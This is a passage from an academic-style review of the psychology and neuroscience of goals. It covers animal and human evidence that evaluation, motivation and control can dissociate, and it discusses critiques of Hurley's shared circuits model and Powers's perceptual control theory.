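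The definition of an intention raises a similar problem. For an intention about the future, the goals need only be chosen, which happens before the checking stage. But the intention also needs a means-end belief, and the model places such beliefs at the checking stage. Paglieri and Castelfranchi suggest that the processes may run in parallel, and that the four stages are a sequential reconstruction of their combined result. If so, the model could still be right about which beliefs an intention depends on, but it would not describe the order in which people think.

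Their other doubt, about emotions, challenges the postulate that every goal needs supporting beliefs. At nine o'clock, a pang of loneliness may make the woman want to see her friend. In his 2011 slides, Castelfranchi lists emotions and bodily needs among the sources of active goals. He adds that a strong sensation can make a goal more important to someone without giving her any argument for it.

The postulate seems too strong for the activation of goals. A defender could reply that the woman's pang of loneliness involves an implicit belief that she is alone, but she had believed that since six o'clock without wanting to go anywhere. Counting the pang itself as a belief would make the postulate true by definition. A more informative test is whether correcting a belief would remove the goal. If she wants to visit her friend because she thinks he is ill, learning that he is well could end her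 wish, but it would not affect a wish that came from loneliness. The postulate is more plausible for the later stages, because however lonely she feels, she is unlikely to catch a bus to a house she believes is empty.

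## Evidence that the three functions can come apart

When the woman misses her friend, the same wish makes her evening seem bad, gets her out of her chair and keeps her on the right bus. Her case can't show whether these effects depend on different processes, because they all occur together. Researchers have to change one effect and see whether the others change too.

One such result would not settle whether two functions are separate. When a car's battery is low, the radio may still play although the engine won't start, because the starter motor needs more power from the same battery. Separate power supplies become much more likely if another car's engine starts while its radio stays silent. Neuropsychologists call this combined pattern a double dissociation. For evaluation and motivation, it would require one change that affects how good an outcome seems but not how hard the subject pursues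 it, and another that does the reverse.

### Liking food without wanting it

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025) that they believed this too, until experiments on how rats respond to tastes began to change their minds. A rat that has lost most of its dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but it ignores food under its nose and starves unless someone feeds it. If dopamine produced pleasure, the rat would probably be ignoring food because it no longer tasted good.

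Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested this explanation in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and ten others with a harmless solution. Twelve of the 28 ate nothing voluntarily throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery, and the researchers fed them by stomach tube. They squirted sugar water or bitter quinine directly into each rat's mouth, so that it didn't have to approach the liquid or choose to drink it. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes, and gape at bitter ones. The researchers counted these reactions on slow-motion video.

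On average, the 12 rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, two regions deep in the forebrain. They made as many positive reactions to sugar as the healthy rats, and made more to a stronger solution than to a weaker one. The eight that had lost over 98 per cent of their neostriatal dopamine averaged 5.9 positive reactions, against 3.3 for healthy rats. The three rats that had lost over 99 per cent in both regions did not show this excess, but three animals are too few for a firm conclusion.

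These reactions might have been mere reflexes. A rat whose forebrain has been cut off from its brainstem still responds to sugar and quinine, but it can't learn to find a sweet taste disgusting. To see whether the depleted rats could learn this, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them and seven healthy rats an unfamiliar sweet drink, followed by an injection that made them ill. After three pairings, both groups reacted to the drink with disgust. In a third experiment, the tranquilliser diazepam, which makes food taste better to normal rats, increased positive reactions to sugar in both groups. If, as Berridge and Robinson expected, the drug would not make the depleted rats eat, then it changed only their liking.

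Wanting can also increase without an increase in liking. Berridge and Robinson describe an earlier study in which Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but their reactions to pleasant tastes became no more positive and, if anything, more negative. But wanting and liking usually increase together, as they do in response to morphine or natural hunger.

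The test used to show that liking survives the loss of dopamine can also detect a loss of liking; otherwise, the finding would mean little. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, which had nine rats in each group, damage to a small structure below the thalamus reduced positive reactions to sugar but left negative ones unchanged. Researchers have also used the test to find "hotspots" where drugs intensify liking, including one reported in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*.

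Other measures suggest that dopamine does affect liking. Rats lick a spout in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors shorten the bursts in the same way. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* objects that a rat has to approach the spout and keep drinking, so shorter bursts may instead reflect less wanting.

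The same objection applies to tests in which rodents choose between water and sugar water, and the results of those tests conflict. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* found no clear pattern. *Neuropsychiatric and Cognitive Deficits in Parkinson's Disease and Their Modeling in Rodents* lists several studies in which dopamine loss reduced the preference for weak sugar solutions, and one in which it did not change the preference for a stronger solution. The evidence for the dissociation therefore depends heavily on the taste-reaction test, which has the advantage that the rat needn't do anything to get the sugar.

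However, the test measures a rat's response to something already in its mouth. A rat might like sugar without representing any state that it wants to bring about, just as the woman enjoyed the band's music before she had the goal of hearing it. Berridge and Robinson's results are good evidence that two components of reward can be separated, but they are evidence about goals only if the same components are involved when an animal pursues a state that it represents.

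### Wanting something that was always disgusting

Motivation can also diverge from past pleasure. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid into the cage just before a squirt of brine reached their mouths. The brine was as salty as the Dead Sea. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

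Injections then made the rats sodium deficient for the first time in their lives. The next day the salt lever appeared without any brine. The rats ran to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, although salt at that strength had only ever disgusted them. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

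A theory on which the pull of a cue is just the value learned from past experience can't explain this. Robinson and Berridge use a model that combines the learned value, r, with a factor κ for the animal's present bodily state. If we leave out a term for later rewards, the pull of the cue, w, is:

w = r + log κ

Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the rat's training state, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so w is −2 and the rat stays away. If sodium deficiency raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and w rises to about 3. The model adds the logarithm because multiplying −2 by 150 would make the lever more repulsive.

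But the same addition would give the lever that predicted nothing a pull of 5, and the rats ignored that lever. κ must therefore apply only to cues for salt, so the rat must have stored what the lever predicts as well as how unpleasant the salt was. Robinson and Berridge accept this and attribute the change to a sensory memory of saltiness, to which the salt-deficient rat's brain gives a new value.

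These rats both wanted salt and liked it. Over 80 per cent of them made positive taste reactions while the salt lever was present, before any brine arrived, and when it did arrive they made 40 times as many positive reactions as on any earlier day. The experiment separates present wanting from *remembered* liking. Berridge and Aldridge draw on a similar distinction from economics, between the utility that governs a decision and the utility that a person experiences, predicts or remembers.

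The rats also nibbled the lever, although this was a poor way to get salt. Their behaviour makes more sense if the lever itself had become attractive than if they were following a plan to get salt. Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this attraction from an ordinary desire, which includes an idea of what would satisfy it. The salt experiment provides evidence that the rats anticipated salt, but only weak evidence that they approached the lever in order to get it.

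### Changing the value of a reward

A different experiment tests whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the original version, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, until those rats ate fewer of them. Other rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

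The rats received no pellets during this final test, so they could not learn from it that pressing the lever led to something nasty. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet that it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that pressing produced pellets with its new dislike of them. So at least some rats represent the result of an action, and the value of that result affects whether they act.

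The test also separates goal-directed action from habit. If the sight of the lever triggers pressing directly, a change in the value of the pellets should make no difference until the rat encounters them again. Long training does make rats less sensitive to such changes. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that extra training weakened the effect of a change in hunger on lever pressing, although the effect returned when the rats had more experience of the food at their new level of hunger. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training failed to make human participants' actions habitual.

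The test measures whether the *value* of the result governs the action. A rat that fails it may still expect a pellet, as Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifiers allow. A driver who brakes out of habit would fail it if he kept braking at a junction where he no longer had any reason to stop.

Bernard Balleine found that even a goal-directed action can be slow to adjust when an animal's needs change. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, repeated his design with thirst instead of hunger. They let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink, half of them when thirsty and half when sated with water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. For the test, the experimenters kept half of each group thirsty, let the others drink as much water as they liked, and delivered no rewards.

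| State when first tasting the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

When the rats weren't thirsty, those that had tasted the drink in that state before pressed much less. Those that had tasted it only when thirsty pressed as if they were still thirsty. (The differences among the three higher percentages were not statistically reliable.) A rat has to taste a reward in a given state before its actions reflect what the reward is worth in that state. Dickinson and his colleagues call this incentive learning.

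This result separates motivation from evaluation. The drink was worth less to a rat that wasn't thirsty, but the rat kept pressing because of the value it had stored when it was thirsty. Similarly, a child who has only ever drunk lemonade after football may ask for it just as eagerly on a cold morning, then leave most of the glass.

The lag doesn't affect all actions equally. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sugar water, or to do these in the opposite order. They made half of the rats ill straight after drinking the sugar water and the other half six hours later, which was too late to put them off it. In a test without sugar water the next day, compared with the other group, the rats made ill straight away did less of the second action but as much of the first. In another experiment, the researchers made 16 rats ill straight after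 drinking the sugar water and then let half of them taste it again. Only the rats that had tasted it again cut down on the first action as well as the second.

A rat could therefore act on two different values for the same sugar water at the same time. This helps explain why Robert Rescorla found that rats didn't need to retaste a food before their lever pressing changed. In Balleine and Dickinson's earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing was the last step.

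Balleine and his colleagues suggest that nearby cues, such as the sight of the lever, boost actions close to a reward, while actions further from it depend on the learned value of the result. They cite a 2001 experiment by Laura Corbit, Janice Muir and Balleine that found a double dissociation. Damage to the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, abolished the boost from cues but left rats sensitive to a change in the value of a food. Damage to the core did the reverse. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped cues from boosting lever pressing but did not prevent incentive learning.

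The division also resolves an apparent contradiction described in the forum post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. Sodium-deficient rats behaved as if they knew that salt would now taste good, although they had never tasted it in that state. Rats that had to press a lever for a reward showed no such knowledge. Robinson and Berridge reply that the lever in their experiment was a cue, not a means of getting salt. They add that in earlier studies, rats newly deprived of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again.

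Corbit, Muir and Balleine's double dissociation is the clearest result of this kind, but it separates two kinds of motivation, one produced by a cue and the other by a valued outcome. Only the second involves a goal. The evidence for separating evaluation from motivation is less clear, and most of it concerns taste.

### Knowing the rule without following it

People can sometimes say what they are supposed to do and still not do it. In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996), the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues studied this with a task in which pairs of letters and digits flash up side by side. Participants have to read aloud only the letters on one side. Towards the end of each trial, a plus sign means they should now watch the right side, and a minus sign means the left. Some participants ignored the sign and carried on as before, yet could explain afterwards what it meant.

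Duncan called this goal neglect. It was common in people with frontal lobe damage. Among healthy people, it occurred mainly in those with low scores on a test of general intelligence. In a later study, Duncan and his colleagues found that neglect depended on how many rules the instructions contained, even when participants didn't need the extra rules during the trial. So neglect probably occurred because people lost one requirement while turning a complicated set of instructions into a plan, rather than because the task itself was too demanding.

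Goal neglect is evidence that a stored target provides control only if a comparator uses it. If the wire from a heater's dial has come loose, the dial can still show a target of 20 degrees while the room gets cold.

This result is weaker evidence about evaluation and motivation. A participant who misses the sign may think she is doing well, in which case her evaluation has failed along with her control. She may also not care about the rule, since it came from the experimenter. A better test would be to interrupt her and ask how the trial is going. If she answered that she was reading from the wrong side, and then kept doing so, she would still be evaluating her performance against the goal even though it no longer controlled what she did.

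### Losing the drive to act

Clinicians use the word "apathy" for a lasting loss of goal-directed activity. In a severe form, which can follow damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, patients may do almost nothing on their own initiative but respond normally when told what to do. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), by Liane Schmidt and colleagues, studied 13 such patients, along with 13 people with Parkinson's disease and 13 healthy people. The patients could vary how hard they squeezed a handgrip when instructed to. When a harder squeeze would win them more money, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums. Yet their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, still varied with the sum.

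This study comes closest of all these to testing the three functions in the same people. The patients could match their grip to a target, which is control, and their bodies responded to the amount of money at stake, which suggests evaluation. But the anticipated reward failed to produce effort.

There are two reasons for caution. First, skin conductance measures how aroused a person is, and a large loss can arouse someone as much as a large gain. Second, the patients must have had some motivation, or they wouldn't have squeezed on request. They may have lost the ability to be motivated by a prospect of their own but still responded to other people's instructions.

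A milder loss of drive can change how much effort an animal chooses to make for food. In experiments that John Salamone and his colleagues began publishing in 1991, hungry rats could press a lever for food pellets they liked or eat ordinary chow lying in the cage. They mostly pressed the lever. After a low dose of a dopamine-blocking drug, they pressed less and ate more chow. They had not lost their appetite, and they still preferred the pellets when both foods were free.

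Unlike Berridge and Robinson's rats, these animals kept eating, so the drug's effect was more specific than a general loss of wanting. It might have made the rats weigh effort more heavily. Suppose a rat values the pellets at 10 and the chow at 5, and subtracts 3 for the effort of pressing the lever. Without the drug, it compares 10 − 3 = 7 with 5 and presses the lever. If the drug doubles the amount subtracted for effort, the pellets are worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the rat turns to the chow.

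But halving the pull of both foods would have the same effect. The pellets would then be worth 5 − 3 = 2 and the chow 2.5, and a rat that could have both without effort would still choose the pellets. An experimenter therefore can't tell from these choices alone whether the drug weakened motivation or made the rats more averse to effort. In either case, the rats' preference between the two foods stayed the same while what they were willing to do to get them changed.

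### How an active goal changes evaluation

Functions that can operate separately may still influence each other. Julie Huang and John Bargh argued in *The Selfish Goal* (2014) that an active goal, conscious or not, changes what a person notices, how she interprets it and what she likes in ways that help achieve the goal, and that this may come at the expense of her other interests. In earlier experiments, Melissa Ferguson and Bargh (2004) found that people spontaneously evaluated things more positively when those things were useful for a goal they were still pursuing. For example, the word "water" appeals more to someone who is thirsty than to someone who has just had a drink.

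Pezzulo (2014), in *Goals reconfigure cognition by modulating predictive processes in the brain*, welcomed the theory but thought that it should not begin with humans, because much simpler brains are already organised for achieving goals. He also thought it needed a mechanism, and proposed that goals change what the brain predicts. On this view, a woman looking for her keys might see the hall table differently because her goal has changed what she expects to find there.

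In *Massively representational minds are not always driven by goals, conscious or otherwise*, Huebner and Rupert doubt that "goal" is the right word. They object that talk of conscious and unconscious goals comes from an everyday way of classifying minds, which could hold back cognitive science. They think many other kinds of representation can move people to act. If so, reading a word could change someone's behaviour without activating a goal.

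In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose that people value things differently before and after they take up a goal. On their account, someone choosing what to do next weighs costs and benefits carefully. Once she has started, progress towards the goal matters most, which is how she can spend hours on a game of solitaire that she would not have thought worth ten minutes. They support this with a computational model, findings from neuroscience and admittedly anecdotal observations of daily life.

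If this theory is right, pursuing a goal changes the standard by which a person judges her situation. But the theory also allows for evaluation without motivation. While the solitaire player carries on, she builds up a more balanced estimate of what the game is worth, which doesn't affect her behaviour until her next choice. O'Reilly and his colleagues also suggest that people with depression have particular trouble selecting goals, and may feel better if they manage to become absorbed in one.

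Much of the experimental support for unconscious goals comes from priming studies, in which participants see words related to a goal before they do an apparently unrelated task. In 2001, Bargh and colleagues reported that people performed better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried to replicate this with 98 participants and again with 66, and found no effect in either experiment. David Shanks and colleagues (2015) ran eight replications of studies in which romantic primes had reportedly changed people's spending and risk-taking. The replications included over 1,600 participants in total, and none reproduced the original effects.

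A meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) was more favourable. Across 133 studies in which participants saw words connected with an action or a goal, it found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, enough to put the average primed person ahead of about 63 per cent of unprimed people. The effect was larger when people valued the primed goal, as one would expect if the words activated goals and not just associations. Weingarten and his colleagues judged that publication bias had inflated their estimate only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with the failed replications, and large preregistered studies, which are harder to leave unpublished, would be needed to show which is right.

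Even a reliable priming effect on performance would not show that a goal had changed what people liked. The sodium-deprived rats are better evidence of such a change, because they went from disgust at the brine to liking it within two days. Their need for salt changed their evaluation and motivation together, without any priming.

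## The argument that control alone cannot explain deliberation

When Robinson and Berridge's rats ran short of salt, they began to pursue something they had always avoided. A theory of how agents decide what to do should be able to explain this change. Susan Hurley's shared circuits model describes in five layers how an agent could get from simple feedback to imitation, deliberation and an understanding of other minds. In their commentary on the model, Paglieri and Castelfranchi objected that the agent's target works the same way in all five layers.

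### Hurley's five layers

Hurley wanted to replace what she called the "classical sandwich", a picture of the mind in which perception brings information in, action sends commands out, and thinking is the filling. She argued that the mechanisms that control movement could do much of the thinking. Her model describes how a mind *could* work, and she left open the order in which the layers evolved.

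Suppose a girl wants a jar of jam from a high shelf. Layer 1 is an ordinary feedback loop in which she compares the position of her hand with that of the jar and moves to close the gap.

Layer 2 adds prediction, because feedback can arrive too late to prevent a mistake. When the girl's brain signals to her arm, a copy of the signal evokes what she usually sees and feels next, so she can slow her hand before it knocks the jar over. Prediction also helps distinguish changes she causes from changes in the world. Hurley compares this problem to sitting in a train, seeing the next train slide past, and being unsure which one is moving. If the jar shifts and no signal to her arm accounts for it, something else moved it.

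Layer 3 uses the same associations in reverse. The girl has often watched her own hand close while her brain was sending the signal to close it. The sight of a closing hand therefore tends to evoke that signal, even when the hand is her father's. Hurley calls this mirroring, and it inclines the girl to copy what she sees. Copying facial expressions needs a further explanation, since people rarely see their own faces. Hurley suggests that some of these links are innate and that people may learn others from mirrors or from being imitated.

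Hurley uses "true imitation" in a strict sense, to mean learning a new way to reach an end by watching someone else. When an animal adopts another's goal but finds its own way to it, she calls this emulation. She cites a 1993 experiment by Katherine Nagell and colleagues, in which a demonstrator pulled in a treat with a rake held prongs down, an inefficient method. Two-year-old children did the same and almost never turned the rake over, while chimpanzees who saw a similar demonstration tended to try turning it.

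Layer 4 holds back a movement and registers that it is being held back. Combined with prediction, this lets the girl test an action without performing it. She imagines climbing on a swivel chair, foresees it rolling away, and fetches the stepladder. Hurley calls this "trials and errors in the head", a phrase from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Combined with mirroring, the same inhibition lets the girl follow her father's reach without copying it, and the signal that her own movement is being held back marks the action as his.

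Layer 5 simulates what the girl perceives as well as what she does. She can imagine that her brother will climb on the chair while she fetches the ladder, and plan for that. Hurley thought such simulation could support the kind of reasoning that game theory studies, though she expected people to need language to keep track of what several others believe.

### The objection in four steps

Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue as follows:

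1. Layer 1 compares the input with a target, but the model takes that target as given.
2. The later layers add prediction, mirroring, inhibition and simulated input. None of them changes how a target arises, changes or disappears.
3. The model can therefore explain how an agent decides on a means to a given end, but not how she decides which end to pursue. Deliberation includes both.
4. Mirroring links an observed movement to a motor signal in the observer, and prediction links that signal to its likely results. Nothing links the movement to the *other* agent's target, so the model does not explain how people understand what others are trying to do.

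The girl may wonder whether to take the jam at all, because she promised to leave it for her grandmother. Even if she could perfectly simulate every route to the jar, that would not help her decide.

Hurley can partly answer the claim that targets never change, because she allows one circuit's target to be the means to another's. When the girl decides to use the ladder, standing on it becomes a new target. So the model can produce new targets, as long as they serve an existing one.

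In emulation, a monkey that sees another monkey get food may acquire a new goal. Hurley says that the observer finds the goal *attractive*, but no layer explains why. Observation alone doesn't explain it, because monkeys see other monkeys do many things that they don't want to do themselves.

The same gap appears in strategic reasoning. Hurley discusses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player can simulate all four combinations of moves, but she also has to rank them. She can rank them by their distance from a single target if all she wants is a short prison sentence. But if she also minds betraying a friend, she has to decide how many extra months in prison she would accept to avoid it, and a comparator with a single target can't represent that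 choice.

The objection about other people's targets is also partly right. Suppose the girl's father knocks a spoon to the floor while reaching for the jar. Her predictive associations may connect his movement with both results without indicating that he wanted the jar. Hurley could reply that the girl's own reaching usually serves to grasp something, so running the association backwards would retrieve grasping as his goal. Hurley cites recordings from monkeys that support this kind of reply. Some of their neurons fire when an experimenter reaches behind a screen that hides an apple, but not when the monkey has seen that there is nothing behind the screen, so these neurons respond to more than the hand's movement. However, running associations backwards can only recover goals that the observer already associates with the movement.

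### Three amendments and a reply

Paglieri and Castelfranchi propose three changes to the model. First, it should allow several targets to be active at once, because one action can serve one target and hinder another. An animal that feeds in the open gets food but exposes itself to predators. Second, the model should let targets come and go, and let the comparator register a mismatch without triggering action. Third, mirroring should include the target, so that someone who sees a movement can work out what it is for.

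Registering a mismatch without acting may be the easiest of these to add, because layer 4 already inhibits action. The girl could notice that the jar is still on the shelf and not reach for it. But the model doesn't include a way to use the mismatch once she has held back, such as weighing her wish for jam against her promise.

Kiverstein and Clark, who replied on Hurley's behalf, accept that the model does not naturally capture evaluation and motivation, and agree that both are central to producing and understanding intentional action. In their view, this limit is appropriate because Hurley meant to describe only one ingredient of intelligence, which first appears in simple forms of control and still contributes to more sophisticated ones.

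This is a fair reading of the body of her article, where she usually writes of "instrumental" or "strategic" deliberation and says that other processes, including language, are also important. But the title uses "deliberation" without qualification. The objection therefore holds against the title, but leaves much of the article unaffected.

The reply leaves a disagreement about when to add evaluation and motivation to the model. Kiverstein and Clark think researchers can add them later, whereas Paglieri and Castelfranchi doubt that the project can succeed unless the model includes them first. Kiverstein and Clark are right about control, since a control loop works the same way wherever its target comes from. But a model of deliberation would also have to explain how targets are chosen, so Paglieri and Castelfranchi have the better case there.

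Alvin Goldman (2008), in *Does one size fit all?*, raised a related doubt about building everything on control theory. There is good evidence that people's brains use copies of motor signals and feedback from the movement when they move. But people also mirror each other's feelings. Seeing someone else's disgust, for example, engages the insula, a brain region involved in feeling disgust oneself. Goldman saw no evidence of a comparable feedback loop for disgust, pain or touch. He preferred the simpler explanation that cells become connected when they are repeatedly active together. Clark was inclined to agree that it would be premature to explain all mirroring by control theory, though he and Kiverstein thought the attempt worthwhile.

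Goldman's doubt is relevant to the objection because Paglieri and Castelfranchi think that understanding an action includes appreciating that its success or failure matters to the agent. If the girl understands her brother's disappointment by feeling some of it herself, she may rely on a process that involves no control loop.

### Higher loops that set lower targets

Control theorists have a stronger reply than Kiverstein and Clark's. In Powers's theory, the output of a higher loop is the target of a lower one. *Behavior: The Control of Perception* described this arrangement 35 years before the exchange, and *Control of perception should be operationalized as a fundamental property* (2011) proposes using the resulting hierarchy to model complex cognitive control.

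Suppose a driver wants to stay 40 metres behind a car travelling at 60 miles per hour, and the gap has shrunk to 30 metres. A higher loop perceives the gap and lowers the target speed by one mile per hour for each missing metre, so the target falls to 50. A lower loop perceives the speed and works the pedals until the driver's car is doing 50. As the gap widens, the target rises, reaching 60 when the gap is back to 40 metres. If the road climbs, the lower loop presses the accelerator harder, and the higher loop doesn't need information about the hill.

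Yin stresses that the higher loop specifies what the lower one should perceive, not what it should do. If the higher loop eased off the accelerator directly but left the target speed at 60, the lower loop would detect the loss of speed and press the accelerator again, working against the higher loop.

For most targets, this answers the complaint that control theory has to take its targets as given. The driver's target speed changes from moment to moment, each time because of an error in the loop above. Yin's example of a hot cup has more levels. A reflex would normally make someone let go of a cup that hurts his hand. A higher loop, whose target is to keep hold of the cup, raises the amount of pain needed to trigger the reflex. Above that there may be a loop whose target is to avoid embarrassing himself. Asking *why* he does something leads up the hierarchy, and asking *how* leads down.

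Some evidence supports the nested arrangement. In an experiment that Richard Marken and Powers published in 1989, people used a handle to keep a cursor on a target, and the computer occasionally reversed the handle's effect. For about half a second after a reversal, people's corrections drove the cursor further from the target, as expected of a loop whose feedback had turned positive. Then people reversed their corrections and regained control. This suggests that a slower process supervises the fast loop. Marken's *Exploring the Hierarchy* (2021) describes one line of research on whether control systems are nested in this way and another on whether each level controls the type of perception that Powers assigned to it.

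Some learned behaviours are slow to change when they start to prevent a reward. Yin describes pigeons that had learned to peck a lit key because the light came on before food. When experimenters arranged for each peck to cancel the food, the pigeons did not immediately peck less. By contrast, a person who can't push a door open soon tries pulling it. Yin takes this ability to reverse an action as a mark of goal-directed control. But this is flexibility about means, since the person's end is still to open the door.

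### Where the hierarchy stops

The series of "why" questions has to end. In the abstract of a 1973 *Science* article, Powers wrote that the highest targets "are inherited". Yin's candidates for the top level, such as blood glucose, are what the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called essential variables.

In Powers's hierarchy, each level gets its targets from the level above, and the top level gets its targets from evolution. This appeal to evolution is a smaller concession than it seems, because Paglieri and Castelfranchi also say that evolution sets an agent's basic targets. They differ from Powers in using appraisal to explain how agents get from those few inherited targets to the thousands of others they pursue.

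Powers's answer is reorganization. According to *Reorg evolution* (2022), he and his colleagues proposed it in 1960 as an updated form of trial and error, though their models of learning lagged behind their models of skilled performance. When an important variable leaves its target, the error causes random changes in the control systems themselves, which continue until the error shrinks.

A hungry baby shows why this might work. Her inherited responses can't put milk in her stomach. The error in her blood sugar makes her other control systems change at random, until one change makes her turn towards her mother's voice, and milk follows. The error shrinks, the changes stop, and she keeps the new arrangement, so she acquires the target of being near her mother without anyone having to give it to her.

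But reorganization uses error differently from an ordinary loop. The driver's error determines which way to change his speed and by how much, while the baby's error determines only whether to keep changing, not which change would help. The baby's error measures how badly things are going, which is very close to what Paglieri and Castelfranchi mean by evaluation. So the control theorist can answer their objection only by including something like the function they said was missing.

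Reorganization is also a poor substitute for deliberation, because an agent has to make real mistakes to learn from them. A mouse that learned about owls this way could be killed by its first mistake. Hurley's fourth layer can help. If an agent could simulate a change, hold back her actions, and predict the effect on her essential variables, she could reject bad targets before pursuing them. A model that combined Hurley's simulations with Powers's hierarchy would answer much of the objection, although neither theory does so by itself.

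An account based on control alone would still struggle to explain choices that inherited targets don't settle. For example, a woman deciding whether to become a nurse or a music teacher could stay fed, warm and alive in either job. Powers had room for such decisions because his hierarchy includes principles and, above them, "system concepts", such as a person's idea of who she is. A woman who sees herself as a musician has a reason to teach music. But the account would then have to explain why she has that idea of herself rather than another that would keep her equally healthy.

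In *Levels of perception*, a 1992 message to an email discussion, Powers acknowledged that the hierarchy leaves open how one level of perception derives from the level below. He presented the hierarchy as a proposal about which levels exist and how they are related. The nursing decision depends heavily on the missing explanation, because the woman would have to perceive how far she is a musician before she could control "being a musician".

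### Two loops and one mouse

Deliberation matters most when targets conflict. Powers defined conflict as two control systems acting to hold the same quantity at different values, so that neither can correct its own error without increasing the other's.

A mouse wants to eat seeds that lie 10 metres from its burrow, and it also wants to be safe in the burrow. Let x be its distance from the burrow in metres. One loop has a target of 10 and a gain of a, and pulls the mouse outwards with a strength of a·(10 − x). The other has a target of 0 and a gain of b, and pulls it back with a strength of b·x. The mouse stops where the two pulls are equal:

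x = 10a / (a + b)

| Gain of the feeding loop | Gain of the hiding loop | Where the mouse stops | Strength of each pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 metres | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 metres | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 metres | 7.5 |

With equal gains, the mouse stops halfway, where it can neither eat nor hide. Higher gains would improve control in a single loop, but here they only make the two loops pull harder against each other. Making hunger stronger than fear moves the mouse closer to the seeds without getting it there. The result is worse if the loops integrate their errors. When both integrate at the same rate, the mouse still ends up at 5 metres, but each pull keeps growing until one reaches its limit.

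This is a problem for Paglieri and Castelfranchi's first amendment as well as for Powers. Allowing several targets makes conflict possible but doesn't resolve it. The mouse has to pursue one target and suspend the other, rather than act on a weighted average of the two.

A higher loop can do this by changing a target. Suppose one loop controls the mouse's fat reserves. When they are low, it sets both lower targets to 10 metres, and the mouse runs to the seeds and eats. When they are high enough, it sets both to 0, and the mouse goes home. The conflict disappears because the two lower loops now have the same target.

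The problem returns if another higher loop controls the mouse's safety and requires both targets to be 0. A still higher loop could resolve this conflict, but no loop is above the essential variables, which include staying fed and staying uninjured. Reorganization can then change the system at random until the mouse does something that satisfies both, such as feeding at night. If nothing satisfies both completely, reorganization needs a combined measure of error to determine which compromise to keep. That measure has to weight hunger against injury, and these are the weights in the evaluation formula. Natural selection may have set them in mice. People can also think about theirs and sometimes change them, as a smoker does when she decides that her health matters more to her than it used to.

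The method of levels, a form of psychotherapy based on Powers's theory, applies the idea of moving up a level. The therapist asks questions that encourage a person whose goals conflict to notice the higher goals behind them. A man who can neither leave his job nor settle into it might find that he wants to leave in order to be respected and to stay in order to be a good father. He can then look for another way to be both. The hierarchy can help someone deliberate in this way, but if no such solution exists, he still has to decide what to do.

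### Working out what someone else wants

The rest of the objection concerns other people's targets. Iris van Rooij, Willem Haselager and Harold Bekkering argued in another commentary on Hurley that one can't infer a goal from a movement, because the same movement serves different goals in different contexts. A colleague who picks up a pen may be about to write, point at something, or give the pen away.

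Hurley could allow a movement to evoke several possible goals, but the observer would then have to select the most plausible one, and van Rooij and colleagues point out that such inferences can require an unmanageable amount of computation. She could instead count the context as part of the observed action, but then the observer has to decide which parts of it are relevant, which is no easier. Bhismadev Chakrabarti and Simon Baron-Cohen, also replying to Hurley, gave a simple example in which a tendency to copy would be a hindrance. Two people carrying a heavy log have to swing its ends in opposite directions to get it through an exit, so when one steps left, the other has to step right.

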